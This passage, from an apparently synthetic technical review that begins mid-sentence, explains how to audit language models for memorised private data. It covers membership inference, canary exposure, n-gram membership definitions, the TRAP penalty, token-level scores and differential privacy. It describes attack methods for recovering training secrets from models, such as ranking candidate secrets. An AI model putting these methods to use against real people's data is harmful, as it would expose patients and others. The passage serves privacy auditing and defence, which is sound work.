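which looks like guessing. The true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% is about 1.1%, which is 11 times what guessing would give.

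*(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) shows that membership tests with nearly equal AUC can have very different true-positive rates at a low false-positive rate. On GPT-2 models fine-tuned on news articles, the paper's new test had an AUC of 0.878 and an older test had 0.877, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the new test identified 12.0% of the training texts and the older one 1.6%. Longer training can even move the two measures in opposite directions. Between one epoch and four, the new test's AUC rose from 0.843 to 0.945, while its true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% fell from 23.0% to 16.2%.

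### Choosing the reference and the held-out texts

The simplest membership test without a reference model averages the log-probability of the tokens, so it can't distinguish memorised text from text that any model would predict easily. Another standardises each token's log-probability using the mean and spread of the model's own predictions at that position. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that this correction fails on the worst leaks. As a token's predicted probability approaches 1, its distance from the mean and the spread both shrink towards zero, and a completely memorised name scores about the same as an easily predicted word. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 clinical cases and compared the diagnoses with held-out ones. The share of held-out diagnoses that outranked the median training diagnosis was 1.1% by plain probability and 23.4% by the standardised score.

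*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* ranks reference models by how close they come to the ideal, which is the same model trained without the document. No outside attacker has that model, but an auditor with a few thousand records and the training recipe can usually train it.

The held-out texts matter as much as the reference. If they come from a later year or a different source than the training data, the test may detect that difference instead of membership. For example, a hospital that changes its note template in January can't use that year's notes as the held-out set for a model trained on older ones. The safest method is to assign records to the training or held-out set at random.

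Membership inference generally works less well on pretraining data than on fine-tuning data. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) trained many reference models for GPT-2-style models of up to a billion parameters. Their strong test succeeded, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. According to *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), membership inference on a model of fixed size gets harder as the training set grows. A small private collection is therefore an easier target than a web corpus.

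### Canaries and exposure

A canary is an invented secret that an auditor plants in the training data. Mireshghallah and colleagues planted 50 copies of the sentence "the secret number is 940955". They then measured its exposure, a score that Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019. The auditor lists every value that the secret could have had, ranks them by their probability under the model, and computes

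exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

There are a million six-digit numbers, so a secret ranked first has an exposure of about 20 bits and one ranked last has 0. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. A number the model has not memorised has a random rank, which gives 1.4 bits on average.

These are the average exposures over three runs:

| Training data | All parameters | Output layer only | Larger adapters | Smaller adapters |
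|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company emails | 1.42 | 10.78 | 14.54 | 0.83 |
| Penn Treebank | 7.03 | 12.0 | 12.40 | 4.54 |
| Wikipedia | 1.32 | 10.77 | 2.02 | 0.44 |

The larger adapters had the highest exposure on two of the three datasets, although the paper concludes that training only the output layer leaks most and that exposure agrees with membership inference. Full fine-tuning left no detectable trace of the secret on the emails or on Wikipedia, since its exposure values there, around 1.4, are what guessing would give.

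An exposure of 14.54 corresponds to a rank of about 42 in a million. The model's greedy output would almost certainly contain a different number, so n-gram recall would probably be zero, but an attacker who could try about 42 numbers would find the right one.

Exposure values are comparable only if they were computed with comparable candidate lists. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues ranked real names and phone numbers, not canaries, against at most 63 other values of the same type, so exposure could not exceed 6 bits. Dependence on the candidate list also made the canary results of Ramesh and colleagues unstable.

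Canaries do not have to look like identifiers. Zhao and colleagues planted invented drug names, which stayed in the records after a program removed names, phone numbers and addresses. They tested the model by giving it the start of a patient's record and, separately, by asking a question such as which medication beginning with "M" the patient had been prescribed. The question can reveal a memorised link between patient and drug even if the model never reproduces the record.

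### What each measure misses

Membership inference can detect a record that the model never writes. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives each of the six tokens of Mariska Okafor's name a probability of 0.2, and a reference model gives each 0.01. The full name is 64 million times as probable under the fine-tuned model, which is very strong evidence of membership. But the probability that a sampled output contains the name is

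0.2⁶ = 0.000064,

or about one in 15,600. An auditor who collects ten outputs will almost certainly find a 4-gram recall of zero. *How much do language models memorize?* reports a real case of this kind, in which membership inference scored 0.97 and the extraction rate was 0.

The length of a name also affects how often the model outputs it. With the same per-token probability of 0.2, a two-token surname would appear in one output in 25. A membership score averaged over tokens would be the same for both names, although the model is far more likely to output the shorter one.

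A model that reproduces a record made up mostly of template text has high n-gram recall, but the membership score will be close to chance because a reference model trained on other patients' notes will assign the template an equally high probability.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) states that successful extraction of a text implies it was in the training data, but a text can be in the training data without being extractable. The implication holds only if chance and common wording can't explain the match.

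The two approaches can also be combined. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) uses n-gram overlap as a membership score. The method prompts the model with the start of a text, samples several outputs, measures how much each overlaps with the rest of the text, and labels the text a member if the combined overlap passes a threshold. It doesn't need the model's probabilities, so it works on models available only through a chat window.

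Probabilities can in turn help check extracted text. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) tested membership scores at two stages of an attack. Complex scores did little better than the text's plain probability at choosing the best candidate among several outputs. They were more useful for confirming a candidate, where some reduced false positives.

### Defining membership by shared n-grams

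All of these tests assume that it is clear whether a text was in the training data, but with near-copies and templates it often isn't. Under one common definition, a text is a member if it shares at least one n-gram with any training text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) formalises this definition. Developers use versions of it to check whether test questions have leaked into training data, as Llama 3's developers did with 8-grams.

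This definition works badly on templated or short records. The phrase "was admitted with chest pain; record number" is eight tokens long, so at n = 8 every note that contains it counts as a member, including notes that were not in the training data. At n = 50, a support ticket shorter than 50 tokens can't count as a member even if it was in the training data.

Liu and colleagues also show that a model can reproduce text that shares no n-gram with its training data. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document. The models completed the next 25 tokens exactly for about 77,000 to 176,000 documents, depending on model size. The researchers then removed these 50-token sequences from the data, trained new models from scratch, and repeated the test.

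When the researchers removed only exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40% of the sequences. One was the opening of the US Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" inserted, which the model could presumably reconstruct from similar versions. The researchers searched for near-copies of a random selection of the sequences that the models still completed, and found some for every one. When they removed any stretch of text that shared a 5-gram with a sequence, the models still completed about 1% of the sequences. These were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. A model trained on different data often completed them too, so a membership test with that model as the reference would give them low scores.

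Next they tried to cause the effect on purpose. They took texts of about 250 tokens that were too recent for the models to have seen, including a news article and a company blog post, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each. They used three kinds of alteration:

- cutting the text into chunks and filling the rest with random tokens;
- replacing tokens throughout the text with random ones;
- switching letters at random between capitals and lower case, which changes how the tokeniser splits the words.

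They then fine-tuned open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on the altered versions. Chunks of 25 tokens mostly failed, and even chunks of 100 worked only for some models. But a 0.5-billion-parameter model could reproduce the original text exactly after training on versions in which about half of the tokens were random. Changing the capitals also generally worked, and larger models did better.

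Liu and colleagues point out that the altered versions still contain the information in the original, so the definition of membership is at fault. The same problem could arise in a hospital's files if a note also exists with typing errors, in capitals, or with words missing. An auditor who deletes every exact match at a patient's request could leave enough versions for the model to reconstruct the note. This is less likely than in the experiment, though, because few notes exist in hundreds of versions.

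### Scoring only the sensitive span

Whole-record membership scores have the same problem as plain n-gram recall, because most of the tokens they average are standard wording. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoid this by scoring only the sensitive span. Using their pair of models trained on random halves of the records, they compute for each token x_t

advantage(x_t) = log P_M(x_t | earlier tokens) − log P_R(x_t | earlier tokens),

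where M is the model trained on the half with the record and R is the model trained on the other half. They then average this over the tokens of the span.

Take the invented note about Mrs Drentig:

| Token | P_M | P_R | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr | 0.5 | 0.001 | 6.2 |
| ent | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| ig | 0.75 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| asthma | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.1 |

The surname has an average advantage of 3.4. If it appears once in a 500-token note whose other tokens have an average advantage of 0.1, the average over the whole note is 0.12, barely above the 0.10 it would be without the surname.

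The expected average advantage over every token the model trained on equals the gap between the model's loss on held-out text and its loss on training text. Developers already watch this gap for signs of overfitting, and the advantage shows which tokens contribute to it.

The researchers tested the method on the essays, application files and clinical cases described earlier, again cutting the prompts so that the model could not copy the answer from them. The 6,535 essays had realistic substitutes for the original names and numbers, and each half of the application files covered 2,198 applicants. The researchers also computed three scores that need no reference model (the span's probability, its standardised probability and exposure) and converted each score's AUC to 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. They compared every result with an untrained model's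 score.

Most of the experiments used models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. In nearly all of them, training beyond the epoch with the lowest validation loss increased memorisation. It kept rising until roughly ten times that epoch and then levelled off, so a model whose validation loss is lowest at epoch 3 might go on memorising more until about epoch 30. The cleanest comparison consists of 35 pairs of runs on the application files, with identical settings except for the length of training:

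| Measure (average of 35 pairs) | Stopped at lowest validation loss | Trained longer |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, secret codes only | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| AUC, all tokens | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Exposure (maximum 6 bits) | 2.36 | 3.60 |
| Advantage over the reference | 0.84 | 4.03 |

At the lowest validation loss, the score over all tokens was slightly worse than guessing, but the score over the secret codes already showed memorisation. Stopping early therefore helped but did not remove the leak. The stopping point also mattered. In two runs of a billion-parameter model on the essays, the validation losses after one and two epochs differed by less than 0.02, but memorisation differed by about a factor of two.

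Smaller training sets and higher learning rates also increased memorisation. The effect of the learning rate remained when the researchers compared models with the same training loss, and they could not explain why. Larger models did not consistently memorise more when training stopped at the lowest validation loss.

Even strong memorisation of this kind produced little exact copying. On application files whose secret numbers followed an unlearnable rule, models reproduced at most 15% to 20% of the training applicants' numbers when they were not given the file. An n-gram test of these outputs would have missed the other 80% or more, even though many of those numbers had become unusually probable.

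The advantage can also be used as a training penalty, which is the method that gives the paper its name. TRAP adds

w × max(0, advantage − ε)

to the loss of each token, where w is the strength of the penalty and ε is a threshold. If every token in a span stays below the threshold, a span of L tokens is at most e^(Lε) times as probable as under the reference. With ε = 0.1, Okafor's six-token name could be at most 1.8 times as probable. Slack and Al Moubayed's penalty, by contrast, compares the model with its base model, so it also penalises templates and other general patterns that the model should learn from the records.

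The researchers tested TRAP on the set that hides 20 "favourite numbers" among 2,000 examples. A model with 160 million parameters, trained through a large adapter, had a worst-case score of 0.51 without the penalty and 0.14 with it. An untrained model scored 0.11. The penalty raised the model's held-out loss only slightly. Most general methods for reducing overfitting changed memorisation very little.

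There are three reasons for caution. The model an organisation would release learns from only half of the data. With 20 secrets, scores of up to about 0.27 can occur by chance, so small differences between defended models mean little. The researchers also did not test an attacker who trains reference models to get around the defence.

### A score for each token

Tao and Shokri also argue that a single score for a whole text hides where the leak is. A model makes a separate prediction at each position, so their test, InfoRMIA, gives every token its own score:

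score = log(P_M(x_t) / P_R(x_t)) + D(R, M).

The first part is the same comparison as in TRAP. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens differ from the reference's. A text of k tokens has k − 1 scores, which an auditor can display as a heat map over the text.

They fine-tuned models on a synthetic dataset in which labels mark the private details, and found only a weak correlation between a text's overall score and the score of its private tokens. Two of the ten texts with the highest overall scores, a French business plan for an online shop and an announcement about software for children's doctors, had no private tokens. The text with the highest overall score averaged 0.451 over all tokens and 0.243 over the private ones. In other texts, averaging over all tokens hid high scores on private tokens.

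On this dataset, private tokens scored slightly lower on average than other tokens. On the news articles, names of people and titles of artworks scored highest. Whether a high overall score means that private details have leaked therefore depends on the dataset, so an auditor has to look at the scores of the private details themselves.

Averaging the token scores gave a membership test almost as good as scoring the whole text, with an AUC of 0.836 against 0.843 on news articles after one epoch. Token scores therefore add detail with little loss in AUC, but auditors still have to mark the sensitive spans, which introduces errors.

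### People hidden by the average

Some people's records can also be easy to identify even when the average is low. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured this on seven medical datasets of images, heart recordings and health records, using models that classified patients' data and did not generate text. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random selection of about half of the patients. They calculated an AUC for each record by comparing the models trained on it with those that were not. A patient's score was the highest AUC among their records, because identifying one record is enough to reveal that the patient was in the training data.

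In every dataset, some patients were highly vulnerable, although the overall AUC was close to that of random guessing. For the skin-disease images, the share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 was zero for the smallest model, one in 10,000 for a larger model and one in ten for the most accurate model. Some patients were still vulnerable when the attacker knew only basic details such as their age, sex, symptoms and vital signs.

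The risk also differed between groups. In emergency-department records, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were 126% more common among the most vulnerable 1% of records than in the whole dataset. Black patients were 31% more common and cancer patients 18%.

As with the child protection files, being in the training data can itself be a disclosure. If a model is trained on cancer patients to predict how they will respond to a treatment, knowing that someone is in the training set reveals that they have cancer. N-gram recall can't detect this disclosure unless the model writes something about the patient.

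Knolle and colleagues leave open whether the same people are most exposed to other kinds of attack, and their figures may not apply to language models. But the statistical problem is the same. Scoring one patient reliably takes many training runs, which is feasible when the model and the collection are small.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Membership inference and n-gram recall measure what one set of tests finds. Differential privacy limits what any test could find. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every possible set of results S and every record r,

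P(S | trained with r) ≤ e^ε × P(S | trained without r) + δ,

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can change the model at each step and adds random noise.

If S is "the test labels r a member", the formula becomes

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

At ε = 2, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can detect at most about 0.74% of members. At ε = 8, the right-hand side of the formula is almost 3, which is not a useful limit, although a more detailed analysis of the noise can give a tighter bound. The same reasoning applies to the model's outputs. If a model trained without the record would produce a six-digit secret once in a million outputs, a model trained with it would produce the secret at most about seven times in a million at ε = 2, and about once in 335 at ε = 8 (ignoring δ).

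The guarantee covers one unit of data, and the developer chooses the unit. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that Google pretrained the model with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Some documents appeared up to seven times in its training data, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For a patient with several notes, ε can grow in proportion to the number of notes. The family-practice patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' study had 14 notes each on average, so a guarantee of ε = 2 per note could be as weak as ε = 28 for a patient with 14 notes. Knolle and colleagues found that, at ε = 1 per record, the AUC of some patients with several records was higher than the guarantee would allow for a single record. Counting each patient as one unit would solve this problem.

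Differential privacy also does not stop a model from learning what many records share. This is one reason so many names remained in the output of Ramesh and colleagues' private models. Using it only for fine-tuning does not protect anything the base model memorised earlier.

Differential privacy can greatly reduce a model's performance. VaultGemma answered 51.8% of one set of science questions correctly, against 71.3% for a comparable model trained without it. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' test with 20 rare secrets, privacy budgets strict enough to bring memorisation close to the untrained model's level raised the held-out loss to between 4 and 18 times that of the undefended model. TRAP brought memorisation close to the same level with a loss about 1.7 times that of the undefended model.

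A differential privacy guarantee holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it comes from the training procedure and not from the model's behaviour. An empirical score doesn't provide that assurance. Google's developers prompted VaultGemma with about a million extracts from its training data and found no exact or approximate copies, but without the guarantee this would show only that one kind of prompt had failed. According to *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, without differential privacy only the weakness of the attack protects the data, and the organisation usually can't control that.

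Empirical scores are still useful when the formal privacy guarantee is weak. Zhao and colleagues used ε = 8, which formally permits almost any leak, and counted each copy of a record separately. The invented drug names were still hard to predict after 64 copies, while ordinary fine-tuning made them easy to predict. In such cases the formal limit is probably far above the real risk, and the tests give a better idea of what an ordinary attacker would achieve. They can't rule out a better attack, and a small test may miss even a moderate leak, since an AUC of 0.63 with 20 secrets is within the range of chance.
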